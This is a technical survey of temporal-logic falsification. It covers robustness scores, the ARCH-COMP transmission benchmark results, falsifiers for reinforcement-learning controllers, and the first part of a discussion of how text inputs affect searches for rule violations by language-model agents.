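# Temporal-logic falsification of learned agents that take language as input

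## Temporal rules, robustness scores and the search for violations

Falsification is the automated search for an input that makes a system break a rule about its behaviour over time. Engineers developed the method for cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and aircraft in which software controls physical equipment. They write a requirement in a formal language, for instance that a car's speed stays at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds of a drive. Then they simulate the drive with some throttle and brake inputs, compute how close it came to breaking the requirement, and use that number to choose the next inputs. If a run breaks the requirement, it exposes a fault, and the engineers can replay the run.

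Requirements of this sort apply equally well to learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many learned agents now take language as input. For example, a robot policy follows a written instruction, and a language model that works for a bank reads a customer's message and then calls the bank's software. A rule about what such an agent does, and in what order, has the same form as a rule about a car. The inputs differ, because there is no continuous scale from one sentence to the next as there is for a throttle set between 0 and 100. How much of the method still applies depends on how its parts work.

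### Traces, predicates and formulas

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run of a system. A simulated car's trace contains its speed, engine speed and gear over time. For a tool-using agent, meaning a language model that acts by calling external functions and reading their results, the trace is a list of calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a checker for such agents that stores each step as the tool name, arguments, result and position in the run.

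A *predicate* is a basic statement that holds or fails at one step of a trace, such as "speed is at most 120" or "the agent called transfer". A *temporal formula* is a rule about the whole trace. It combines predicates with NOT, AND and OR and with operators that refer to time:

- G φ ("always", or "globally"): φ holds at every step from the current one on.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at the current step or at some later one.
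- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at the current step or at some later one, and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators can be nested, as in Elkoussy and Perez's example G(search → F cite), which a trace satisfies if every call to search is eventually followed by a call to cite.

Three versions of temporal logic matter here, and they differ in what their predicates describe and in whether the trace ends. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to the design of computer systems, has predicates that are true or false at each step and traces that never end. This suits a server that is meant to run forever, but it suits an agent less well because an agent finishes its task. LTLf keeps the symbols of LTL but interprets them over traces with a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, showed that this changes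 what some formulas mean. On an infinite trace, GF φ means that φ keeps recurring without end. On a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step, and so does FG φ, which is a stronger condition than GF φ on an infinite trace. A rule copied from a textbook on servers into a checker for agents may therefore express a different requirement. Rules of the form G(ψ → F φ), like the one about search and cite, still make sense on finite traces.

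Signal temporal logic (STL) compares numeric signals with thresholds and attaches time windows to its temporal operators, so the speed requirement becomes G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced the logic. In a later example from Maler and Ničković, a signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and after a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Time in STL is continuous, and a signal may in principle run forever. But if every window in the formula has an end, only a finite stretch of the signal matters, so a finite simulation can determine whether the requirement holds.

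### Searching for a violation and proving there is none

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) defines falsification as the problem of finding an input signal for which a model's output signal violates a given temporal formula. The paper contrasts this with monitoring, where the input is fixed and a program only checks the resulting trace.

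The input that a falsifier looks for, together with its trace, is a *counterexample*. One counterexample refutes the claim that the system always obeys the rule. Formal verification instead seeks a mathematical proof that no permitted input leads to a violation, and such proofs are hard to obtain for physical systems. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) points out that when a system's state ranges over an infinite space, the verification problem is in most cases undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every instance. Proofs are also difficult for industrial models that contain large tables of measured values. Akazaki and Hasuo mention fuel combustion, which engineers often represent this way because the chemistry is hard to describe with equations. A proof has to deal with the table entry by entry,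 whereas a falsifier only has to run the model.

The trade-off is that a search that finds no violation proves nothing about the inputs it did not try, however long it ran. After ten thousand runs without a violation, the engineer knows only that those ten thousand inputs are harmless. A throttle can follow infinitely many courses over 20 seconds, and the search may never have reached the region where violations occur.

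### The robustness score

A search for violations needs a measure of how close each run comes to breaking the rule. A true-or-false verdict is little help, because a run that stays well under the speed limit and a run that barely stays under it both count as true. Fainekos and Pappas show this with two signals that satisfy the same rule: whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal satisfies the rule by a wide margin, while the other barely satisfies it and breaks it when they add a little bounded noise.

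Their remedy was a number they called the robustness degree. It is the distance from a trace to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict, positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. They defined it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Computing that distance directly is rarely practical, so they also gave a recursive calculation that approximates it from below. Most of the later literature calls the result of this calculation robustness, and *robustness score* refers to that result from here on.

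Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, credit Fainekos and Pappas with the idea and restate it for STL in a way that makes the recursion look almost inevitable. Write true as +1 and false as −1. Then NOT is a change of sign, AND is a minimum and OR is a maximum. The score keeps these operations and changes only the bottom level, where the margin to the threshold replaces ±1. Let ρ(φ, t) stand for the score of formula φ on a given trace at time t, and write each predicate as h(x) ≥ 0 for some function h of the signal values. The clauses are:

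- Predicate: ρ(h(x) ≥ 0, t) = h(x(t))
- Negation: ρ(NOT φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- And: ρ(φ AND ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- Or: ρ(φ OR ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- Always: ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b
- Eventually: ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same t′
- Until: ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over all t′ from t+a to t+b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), m(t′)), where m(t′) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over all t″ from t up to but not including t′

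For continuous signals, the infimum and supremum replace the minimum and maximum. The minimum of an empty set counts as +∞ and its maximum as −∞.

For "speed ≤ 120" the function h is 120 − speed, so the score of G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) is 120 minus the highest speed in the window. The worst moment determines the score of any "always" rule in this way. For the until clause, each moment t′ in the window is a candidate for when ψ comes true. The score of a candidate is either the margin of ψ at t′ or the smallest margin of φ on the way to t′, whichever is lower. The clause's score is the highest candidate score.

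*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) gives an example with a four-sample trace and the formula (x ≥ 0) U[4,9] NOT(x ≥ 10). A trace satisfies the formula if x is below 10 at some moment between times 4 and 9 and is at least 0 at every earlier moment.

| Time | x | Margin of x ≥ 0 | Margin of NOT(x ≥ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
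| 5 | 11 | 11 | −1 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | 12 |
| 10 | −3 | −3 | 13 |

The third column is x, and the fourth is 10 − x, the negated margin of x ≥ 10. Seen from time 0, the window from 4 to 9 contains the samples at times 5 and 7. At time 5, the second margin is −1 and the only earlier value of the first margin is 3, so the candidate score is min(−1, 3) = −1. At time 7, the second margin is 12 and the earlier values of the first are 3 and 11, so the candidate score is min(12, 3, 11) = 3. The final score is the larger of the two, 3, so the trace satisfies the formula. The first sample determines this score, and the trace would have violated the formula if x had started more than 3 lower.

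A *monitor* is a program that computes whether, or by how much, a trace satisfies a formula. It does the same thing with a bigger table. The algorithm that Koll and colleagues build on uses a table with one row for each sample and one column for each part of the formula, and fills it in from the last sample backwards.

Definitions of "until" differ on which moments φ has to cover. The version above includes the current moment and leaves out t′. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) includes t′ as well, while the basic operator of Fainekos and Pappas leaves out both ends. The difference is usually negligible for a signal that varies continuously, but on the four samples above, including both ends gives −1, a violation, and leaving out both gives 11. Two monitors can therefore return opposite verdicts on the same run even if neither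 has a bug, and this happens more easily when the trace is shorter and coarser.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a trace satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. A trace with a score of zero may do either. For example, a speed of exactly 120 satisfies "speed ≤ 120" and violates "speed < 120", but the margin is zero in both cases because the distance to a boundary doesn't show whether the boundary value itself is allowed.

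The size of the score also has a meaning. If a trace has a score of 3, every other trace that stays less than 3 away from it at all times receives the same verdict. Fainekos and Pappas picture this as a tube around the signal. The tube can be narrower than necessary. Take a signal that is constantly 0 and the rule that x always lies either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 without breaking the rule, but the recursion scores each range separately and returns 1. If the rule is that x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0 at every moment, no signal can violate it, yet the constant signal 0 scores zero. For a satisfied formula, the score equals the true distance to a violation if the formula contains only predicates, AND and "always", as the speed limit does.

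The score also largely ignores timing. Donzé and Maler compare signals that must become positive at some point within a window. One is positive for most of the window and another only just before the deadline. Both get the same score because they reach the same peak, although a slight delay would turn the second into a violation. Akazaki and Hasuo give the example of an airbag that has to open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking, where an ordinary STL formula does not distinguish between 1 millisecond and 9.99. Both pairs proposed scores that take account of time. According to Koll and colleagues, the plain version with minimum and maximum is still the most common in testing and monitoring. It summarizes a run rather crudely, but it is good enough for many searches.

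### Falsification as minimisation

The score turns the search for a violation into a numerical optimisation problem. Let M(x₀, u) be the trace that the model M produces from the initial state x₀ and the input u. The task is to minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u), 0), the score of that trace at time 0, over all permitted initial states and admissible inputs. The search stops as soon as the score falls below zero, even if that value is not the minimum, because any trace with a negative score is a counterexample.

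*Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual falsification loop. The falsifier first tries some inputs chosen without regard to the system. An optimisation algorithm then proposes each new input from the scores so far, the simulator runs it, and the monitor scores the trace. Nested minima and maxima make the score a jagged function of the input, so falsifiers generally use search algorithms that do not need derivatives.

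Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two runs of a simulated car under the rule G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). In the first, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window, for a score of about +0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. In the second run, the driver keeps the throttle fully open, the speed reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, and the score is about −0.2. A search that stopped after the first run would have reported no violation, even though a counterexample was close by. The small positive score hinted at this, but a verdict of "true" would not have.

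Falsification can also find good behaviour, as Akazaki and Hasuo note. If the formula is the negation of a desirable property, a counterexample is an input that makes the system satisfy that property.

### A payments agent and its rule

For agents that call tools, a small invented case will do. A payments agent is a language model that handles a company's outgoing payments with three tools: *lookup* fetches the record of a payee, *verify* checks the payee's bank details, and *transfer* sends the money. Each step of its trace is one call. The rule is that no transfer may come before a verification:

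NOT((NOT verify) U transfer)

The inner part, (NOT verify) U transfer, describes the bad event, a transfer with no verification at any earlier step, and the outer NOT forbids it. LTLf is the right logic because the run ends. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition of until requires the first argument to hold at every step from the current one up to, but not including, the step at which the second argument holds.

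Suppose the agent calls lookup, verify, transfer. Transfer holds only at the third step, so the inner formula is true only if NOT verify holds at both earlier steps. NOT verify fails at the second step, so the inner formula is false and the trace satisfies the rule. Now suppose the agent calls lookup, transfer, verify. Transfer holds at the second step, and NOT verify holds at the first, where the agent calls lookup. The inner formula is therefore true, and the trace violates the rule even though the agent calls verify afterwards.

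The choice of "until" also matters here. If the operator leaves out the current step, the two-call trace "verify, transfer" would count as a violation, because the verification happens on the one step that the clause skips. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this for LTL by using the version that includes the current step.

Rules of this shape occur in practice. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises a company's travel manual for an agent that books trips, and one requirement is that the agent must not book before checking the distance. The paper writes this as (NOT booking) W (distance check), where W is the "weak until", which does not require its second argument ever to hold. In the same notation the payments rule would be (NOT transfer) W verify, and the two forms agree as long as each step is a single call.

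The payments rule leaves out much that Anand and colleagues include in their treatment of the travel manual. An agent that calls lookup and then stops satisfies the rule, as does one that does nothing. Anand and colleagues exclude idleness with a separate formula, using F, that requires a booking to eventually succeed. They also track each route separately, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. Under the payments rule, verifying one payee permits transfers to all others, and a verification that came back negative counts as much as one that succeeded. Anyone using the rule in practice would have to write predicates about arguments and results, as Anand and colleagues do when they distinguish a booking call from a confirmed booking.

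A transfer without an earlier verification is a final violation, so a monitor can report it immediately. Elkoussy and Perez observe that a rule with "eventually" in it cannot fail for good until the run is over, because the agent might still make the missing call. Neither rule contains a threshold, so with true as +1 and false as −1, every trace of the payments agent scores either +1 or −1.

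## Numeric inputs: a car transmission and trained controllers

The simulated car that exceeded its speed limit by 0.2 comes from the Automatic Transmission benchmark, a model of a car that changes gear automatically. The driver controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The model computes the speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear, from first to fourth. Researchers have tested falsifiers on versions of this model for well over a decade. It is now part of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between tools that test or verify systems combining software with physical processes. The speed limit, G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), is the competition's rule AT1.

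### A drive as ten numbers

Falsifiers describe a throttle or brake signal by a few values at fixed times, called control points. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spaced evenly over a 50-second drive, and connect each set with a smooth curve. Each drive is then a list of ten numbers, and the falsifier searches a ten-dimensional box.

In their near miss, which scored about +0.4, the throttle points are (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the brake stays at zero. The first four points fall at 0, 8.3, 16.7 and 25 seconds, so the driver starts to ease off the pedal after 16.7 seconds. In the counterexample, which scored about −0.2, all seven throttle points are 100. Within the window, both drives are fastest at second 20. The scores differ because of the fourth point, which determines how far the throttle has dropped by then. The last two points shape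 the curve only after second 25, when AT1 no longer applies, so a search can vary them without affecting the score.

A person who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first. A numerical search works with only ten unlabeled numbers and a score. The violations occur when the early throttle points are near their maximum and the brake is near zero, a corner of the search space that random guesses rarely hit.

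### The 2026 competition

Eight tools entered the falsification category in 2026. Each team ran its own tool on its own computers, ten times per rule because most of the searches involve chance, with at most 1,500 simulations per run (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). The teams reported how many of the ten runs found a counterexample and how many simulations the successful runs needed. Khandait then used a separate program to check whether the submitted inputs stayed within the permitted ranges and broke the rule. In one case, the program rejected a throttle value that was below the limit of 61.2, as required, because the file format had rounded it to exactly 61.2.

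The competition has two input formats. In the free format (Instance 1), each team chooses how to build its input signals. In the fixed format (Instance 2), all teams use signals that hold one value for a while and then jump to another. The transmission's inputs in this format can jump at most once every five seconds.

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. Several tools could not handle every rule, and some needed separate tuning for each rule. The results include a baseline, uniform sampling, which draws every input at random without using earlier scores. In the fixed format, it falsified nine of the ten transmission rules in all ten runs. Success on those nine rules is therefore evidence that a tool's guidance helps only if the tool needs clearly fewer simulations. Uniform sampling never falsified the tenth rule, AT1, in either format.

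### How guided searches choose the next input

The oldest approach here is a random walk that prefers lower scores. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from some input x with score f(x) and propose a new input x′ by picking a random direction and moving some distance along it within the permitted box. They simulate x′ and compute

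α = exp(−β(f(x′) − f(x))).

If x′ scores no higher than x, α is at least 1 and the walk moves to x′. Otherwise, it moves there with probability α. The walk accepts a step from a score of 5 up to 7 with probability about 0.14 when β = 1, and about 0.82 when β = 0.1. These upward steps let the walk leave a valley that contains no violation. In the long run, the walk visits inputs in proportion to exp(−βf(x)), so it visits low-scoring inputs far more often than high-scoring ones. Abbas and colleagues adjust β during the run so that the walk accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. Simulated annealing uses the same acceptance test but gradually lowers a "temperature", which corresponds to 1/β, so that upward steps become rarer.

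Abbas and colleagues compared their walk with uniform sampling on an earlier version of the transmission, in 100 runs of up to 1,000 simulations each. On an easy rule, uniform sampling succeeded in all 100 runs and the walk in 97. On a harder one, the walk succeeded in 51 runs and uniform sampling in none. A local search can use up its simulations near a local minimum that isn't a violation, so it is worth using only if violations are rare.

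Bayesian optimisation gets more information from each simulation by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, after every run. The model predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for each untried input, and the method next tries an input where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is large. Two entries in ARCH-COMP work this way. ConBO-LS treats all the rules for a model as one conjunction, drops each rule once it has falsified it, and shares 1,500 simulations across the whole set, which puts it at a disadvantage in rule-by-rule comparisons. Part-X divides the box into regions, fits a separate model in each, and also estimates what share of the box violates the rule. For AT1 in the free format, its 95% confidence upper bound on that share was 0.07%.

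A *surrogate* is a cheap approximation of the simulator that the search can query in its place. FReaK, which entered in 2025 but not in 2026, uses one to plan whole drives. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe its loop:

1. Simulate a drive and record the signals.
2. Fit a Koopman model to the recordings. Such a model adds new quantities computed from the state (FReaK uses at most 20) so that together they change approximately linearly over time.
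3. Compute the set of states that this model can reach under the permitted inputs.
4. Translate the temporal formula into constraints for a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver finds the reachable trajectory with the lowest score.
5. Run the corresponding input on the real simulator. If the drive breaks the rule, stop; otherwise add the recording to the data and refit.

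Automata learning replaces the numbers with a small set of symbols. FalCAuN sets the throttle to 0, 50 or 100 and the brake to 0 or 325, giving six possible inputs, and chooses a new one every two seconds. It simplifies the outputs using the constants in the formula as thresholds, so for AT1 it records only whether the speed is above or below 120. It then learns a Mealy machine from the simulator's responses to sequences of these inputs. A Mealy machine is a diagram of states in which each input leads to an output and a next state. A model checker, a program that exhaustively explores such a diagram, looks for a path that violates the formula, and FalCAuN tries that path on the simulator. The same machine can be used to check several rules. FalCAuN can miss what happens between the moments it observes, so the competition's checker did not confirm some of its counterexamples.

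These methods differ widely on AT1. In 2025 FReaK needed 4.8 simulations on average in the free format, and Part-X needed 34.9. In 2026 FalCAuN needed 448. All three succeeded in all ten runs. FalCAuN's coarse alphabet probably helps here, because full throttle with no brake is one of its six inputs. ConBO-LS found no counterexample in the free format, and in the fixed format it succeeded in five runs after 1,132 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 version) to propose inputs, succeeded on the first attempt in every run.

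### When one signal drowns out another

Rule AT6a combines two signals:

(G[0,30] rpm < 3000) → (G[0,4] speed < 35)

If the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To violate this rule, a driver has to gain speed quickly without revving the engine. The rule is an implication, which is true if its first part is false or its second part is true, so the score is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds.

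Suppose one drive peaks at 4,500 rpm and reaches a speed of 20 in the first four seconds. Its score is the larger of 1,500 and 15, which is 1,500. A second drive also peaks at 4,500 rpm but reaches a speed of 40. Its score is the larger of 1,500 and −5, which is also 1,500, although this drive already meets half the conditions for a violation. The car's speed does not affect the score as long as the engine speed is hundreds of rpm above the limit. This is the *scale problem*, and it comes from taking a maximum or minimum over quantities with different units.

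Dividing each signal by its typical range helps somewhat, but the best weights depend on the rule and on where the search currently is. ForeSee avoids comparing signals by scoring only selected parts of the formula numerically and reducing the rest to true or false. For AT6a, it can lower the numerical score of the engine-speed part, or treat that part as true or false and lower the score of the vehicle-speed part. Longer formulas offer many such choices, which form a tree that follows the structure of the formula. ForeSee explores this tree with Monte Carlo tree search. It goes down one branch, runs a short numerical search there, and records how low the score fell. It returns more often to branches that gave low scores but still tries neglected ones. Monte Carlo tree search can also run over the input, with a branch for each throttle setting in successive time intervals.

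ForeSee's gain over uniform sampling on the AT6 rules is moderate. In the fixed format in 2026, ForeSee needed 108 simulations on average for AT6a, while uniform sampling needed 157. AT6b and AT6c have the same form with different limits. ForeSee averaged 252 simulations on AT6b and 149 on AT6c, compared with 472 and 327 for uniform sampling.

### Gear rules and plateaus

Rules about the gear cause a different difficulty. AT51 is

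G[0,30]((NOT g1 AND next g1) → next G[0,2.5] g1)

where g1 means that the car is in first gear and "next" means at some moment within the following tenth of a second. In words, whenever the transmission shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. AT54 is the same rule for fourth gear.

Gear takes only whole values, so the score also takes only discrete values. Suppose the monitor expresses "in first gear" as gear ≤ 1.5. The margin is then 0.5 in first gear, −0.5 in second and −1.5 in third. Working through the clauses for AT51 gives a score of +0.5 for every drive that obeys the rule and −0.5 for every drive that breaks it. A drive that stays in first gear for 2.6 seconds after a downshift nearly breaks the rule, but it scores the same as a drive that never shifts down. A region of inputs with the same score is a *plateau*, and here it covers every input except the counterexamples.

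For AT54, with "in fourth gear" written as gear ≥ 3.5, the score changes in steps. It is 2.5 if the car never leaves first gear, 1.5 if it gets no further than second, and 0.5 once it reaches third. These changes can guide a search towards higher gears, but the score is constant between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report plateaus at fixed levels such as 0.5 and think these make the gear rules hard to falsify. Their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, uses a language model to run the search. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, it never falsified AT51 or AT54 in runs of up to 100 simulations.

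On a plateau, the difference f(x′) − f(x) is zero, so α is 1 and the random walk accepts every proposal and moves without direction. Bayesian optimisation does little better, since its model predicts +0.5 everywhere and only the uncertainty distinguishes one input from another. ATheNA, a tool that mixes the automatic score with a hand-written one, therefore gave the automatic score a weight of zero for AT51 and AT54 and relied on throttle patterns found by studying the model.

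The table shows how many of ten runs falsified each gear rule and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in the successful runs. FReaK's results are from 2025. The others are from the 2026 report, which carries over the ConBO-LS and Part-X results from the year before.

| Search | AT51, free | AT51, fixed | AT54, free | AT54, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1 (923.0) | 10 (20.5) | 3 (932.0) | 10 (47.9) |
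| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (13.5) | 10 (739.5) | 10 (31.4) |
| ATheNA | 5 (390.2) | 10 (85.9) | 0 | 10 (119.0) |
| ConBO-LS | 0 | 10 (10.1) | 6 (1,008.3) | 10 (37.4) |
| Part-X | 0 | 10 (13.3) | 3 (862.6) | 10 (85.0) |
| FReaK | 10 (8.7) | 10 (17.7) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (103.0) |
| ForeSee | – | 10 (34.0) | – | 10 (40.4) |
| FlexiFal | – | 10 (77.5) | – | 10 (102.5) |
| CRLFal | – | 10 (40.7) | – | 10 (23.3) |
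| GLLMPro | – | 10 (36.4) | – | 10 (161.0) |

ForeSee, FlexiFal and CRLFal have dashes under the free format, although the report lists results for them there. The FlexiFal and CRLFal results are copies of their fixed-format results, and ForeSee used signals with jumps in both formats. FalCAuN is missing because it cannot express a delay of a tenth of a second with control points two seconds apart.

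In the free format, FReaK falsified AT51 in every run, after 8.7 simulations on average, whereas uniform sampling succeeded in only one of ten runs. This is likely because FReaK's surrogate predicts the signals rather than the score. A drive that scores +0.5 gives a score-guided search no useful information, but its recording still shows how the throttle changed the speed, the engine and the gear. The plateau arises only when the monitor reduces the trace to one number. FReaK can therefore improve its model from every drive, even when the score is uninformative, and then solve for a drive that shifts too soon. A linear model also need not predict whole-numbered gears, so the solver may find a slope where the real system has a step.

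A surrogate does not always help, however. FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts the score from the input, so it works from the same flat data as the other tools. ARIsTEO models the signals, but it searches its surrogate with an ordinary score-guided method, and it failed on AT51 in all ten free-format runs.

In the fixed format, FReaK had little or no advantage over uniform sampling. It needed 17.7 simulations for AT51, compared with 20.5 for uniform sampling, and about twice as many as uniform sampling for AT54. Violations are much more common in this format. Based on the uniform runs, we estimate that about one random input in 14,000 violates AT51 in the free format and about one in 20 in the fixed format, probably because a sudden jump of the throttle easily causes a quick change of gear. A plateau does little harm when counterexamples are that common. The free format also lets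 each team choose its own control points, so part of FReaK's lead there may come from its inputs rather than its search.

Plateaus can also make statistical estimates wrong. For AT51 in the free format, Part-X estimated both the lower and upper bounds on the violating share as zero, although FReaK, ATheNA and one uniform run found violations. When all the sampled scores are identical, a model fitted to them contains no evidence that the score drops sharply anywhere.

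Another solution is to give the score more levels. For systems with discrete modes, Abbas and colleagues replace the single margin with a pair of numbers: how many mode switches separate the current mode from the target, and how far the signals are from triggering the next switch. They compare the first number and use the second to break ties. Even a simplified version that only counts switches falsified one transmission rule with discrete modes in 94 of 100 runs, compared with 55 for uniform sampling. For this method, the tester has to know which modes exist and which switches connect them.

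### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A falsifier works the same way whether a programmer wrote the controller or a training process produced it. Two ARCH-COMP models already contain neural networks, one to keep a levitating magnet in position and the other to regulate a steam condenser. In 2025, FReaK falsified the condenser's rule in all ten of its free-format runs, after 45.1 simulations on average, but no tool falsified it in 2026.

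In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The result is a *policy*, a function from what the program observes to what it does next. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such policies. All are small neural networks with 440 to 1,200 neurons, trained with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for actions that vary continuously. They balance poles, stabilise a quadcopter, steer cars and keep vehicles in a convoy at the right distance.

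In the steering example, the policy observes the car's angle η to the road and its distance d from the centre line, and outputs a steering signal. The rule is G[0,200](|η| < 90° AND |d| < 2.0). Shi and colleagues first ran PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsifier, with simulated annealing. The search had two problems. Running the neural network took 79% of the computing time, and every violation found was of the angle limit, never the distance limit. The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum of its parts' robustness, so the search tends to return to whichever part is easiest to break.

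Their own tool, Synthify, replaces the network during the search with a *proxy program*, a linear formula that imitates it. For the steering policy the proxy is

steering = 0.207 η − 0.313 d − 0.272.

Synthify finds the coefficients by evolution: it perturbs them at random, compares each variant's outputs with the network's, and shifts the coefficients toward the variants that match best. It then splits the rule into its parts (four for the steering policy, 30 for a convoy of eight cars) and picks one to target. It picks at random with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the part with the lowest score so far. Synthify uses simulated annealing to search for a violation of that part in the simulated environment, with the proxy in control. When it finds a violation, it repeats the run with the real network. If the network doesn't break the rule, the violation was spurious, and Synthify uses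 that input to bring the proxy closer to the network.

Shi and colleagues gave both tools 50 attempts per system and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every attempt on all eight systems. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 54.5% of attempts on average, and on three systems it never did. In ten minutes, Synthify found 330 violations on average and PSY-TaLiRo found 42. Synthify's violations covered 83.9% of the parts of the rules, compared with 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo's. On three larger networks, Synthify succeeded in 100% of attempts and PSY-TaLiRo in 39.2%.

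Removing components shows where these gains come from. Without the random choice of parts, Synthify still succeeded in every attempt, but coverage fell to 46.0%. Without the proxy, the success rate fell to 51.7% and the time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds. The proxy's speed cannot explain the drop in success, because both versions made the same number of attempts. Perhaps the score changes more smoothly with the input under a linear controller than under a network, which would make the annealing easier. The proxy's outputs differed from the network's by 19% of their range on average, but only about two violations per 50 attempts were spurious.

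Two choices make these figures look better. Shi and colleagues excluded seven of the fifteen systems in the collection they used because earlier experiments had found no violations in them, so the perfect success rate applies to systems already known to fail. They also chose the probability of 0.9 by comparing eleven values on the same eight systems. They acknowledge that the method is limited to inputs that consist of a few numbers, since a camera image would require a linear formula with a coefficient for every pixel.

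### Policies that choose from a list

All of the policies in that study produce continuous outputs. Many other policies choose from a list of actions, such as brake, coast or accelerate. Such a network typically computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. If the scores are 2.1 for braking, 2.0 for coasting and 0.4 for accelerating, the policy brakes. A slightly different starting position may change the braking and coasting scores to 2.05 and 2.02, and the policy still brakes. With a little more change, coasting has the highest score and the policy coasts instead, which can change the rest of the run.

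This divides the input space into regions within which the policy takes the same sequence of actions. If the rule concerns a physical quantity, such as the distance to the car in front, the score still varies with the starting position within each region and jumps only at the borders. A search can follow this variation, though it may occasionally hit a jump, which sometimes helps it. If the rule concerns the actions themselves, for instance that the policy must never accelerate directly after braking, the score is constant within each region, so the search has no slope to follow, as with the gear rules.

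The policy's preferences show how close a decision was, which can't be seen from its actions alone. In the example, the preferences for braking and coasting differ by only 0.1. A score built on such gaps would fall as the policy approached a forbidden choice, but computing it requires access to the inside of the network. Shi and colleagues mention falsifiers that use intermediate values from controllers as guidance, but like most of the field they treat the controller as a black box, with only its inputs and outputs visible.

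### Reinforcement learning as the search

Reinforcement learning can also produce the falsifier. The searches described so far fix the inputs for a whole drive in advance, simulate it and receive one score at the end. A falsifier trained by reinforcement learning instead observes the speed, engine speed and gear, sets the pedals for the next stretch of the drive, then repeats. Its reward grows as the system comes closer to breaking the rule, so over many drives it learns a policy for causing violations. Adaptive stress testing, discussed again below with a language-model driver, uses the same idea.

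CRLFal, a new entry in ARCH-COMP 2026, trains such an attacker with DDPG, in which one network proposes the next input and a second estimates how much reward will follow from it. After each step, CRLFal evaluates the unfinished trace and rewards the attacker according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, because a single score at the end of a drive would give little information about which pedal movement mattered.

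In the fixed format, with a budget of 100 simulations per run, CRLFal falsified AT1 in all ten runs, after 30.7 simulations on average. Uniform sampling had failed to falsify it with 1,500 simulations. On the gear rules, CRLFal needed about half as many simulations as uniform sampling for AT54 but about twice as many for AT51.

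## What changes when the input is text

Most of the guided searches on the transmission relied on similar drives usually receiving similar scores. For this to hold, the search must be able to make a small change to the input, the system must respond with a small change in its trace, and the monitor must turn that into a small change in the score. Text can undermine each of these conditions separately, and fixing one may not fix the others.

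### No natural small step

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens. A throttle can follow infinitely many courses, but a search can still adjust them gradually, raising or lowering each of a drive's ten control points by 1, or by 0.1 if 1 is too much. Replacing a token doesn't allow such gradual changes. A 20-token prompt has 20 × 49,999, or about a million, neighbours that differ in one token, and they have no order because token 3,001 is no closer in meaning to token 3,000 than any other token is.

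One could measure the size of a change by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Take three instructions to the payments agent:

- Pay the invoice after you verify the account.
- Pay the invoice before you verify the account.
- Check the bank details first, then settle the bill.

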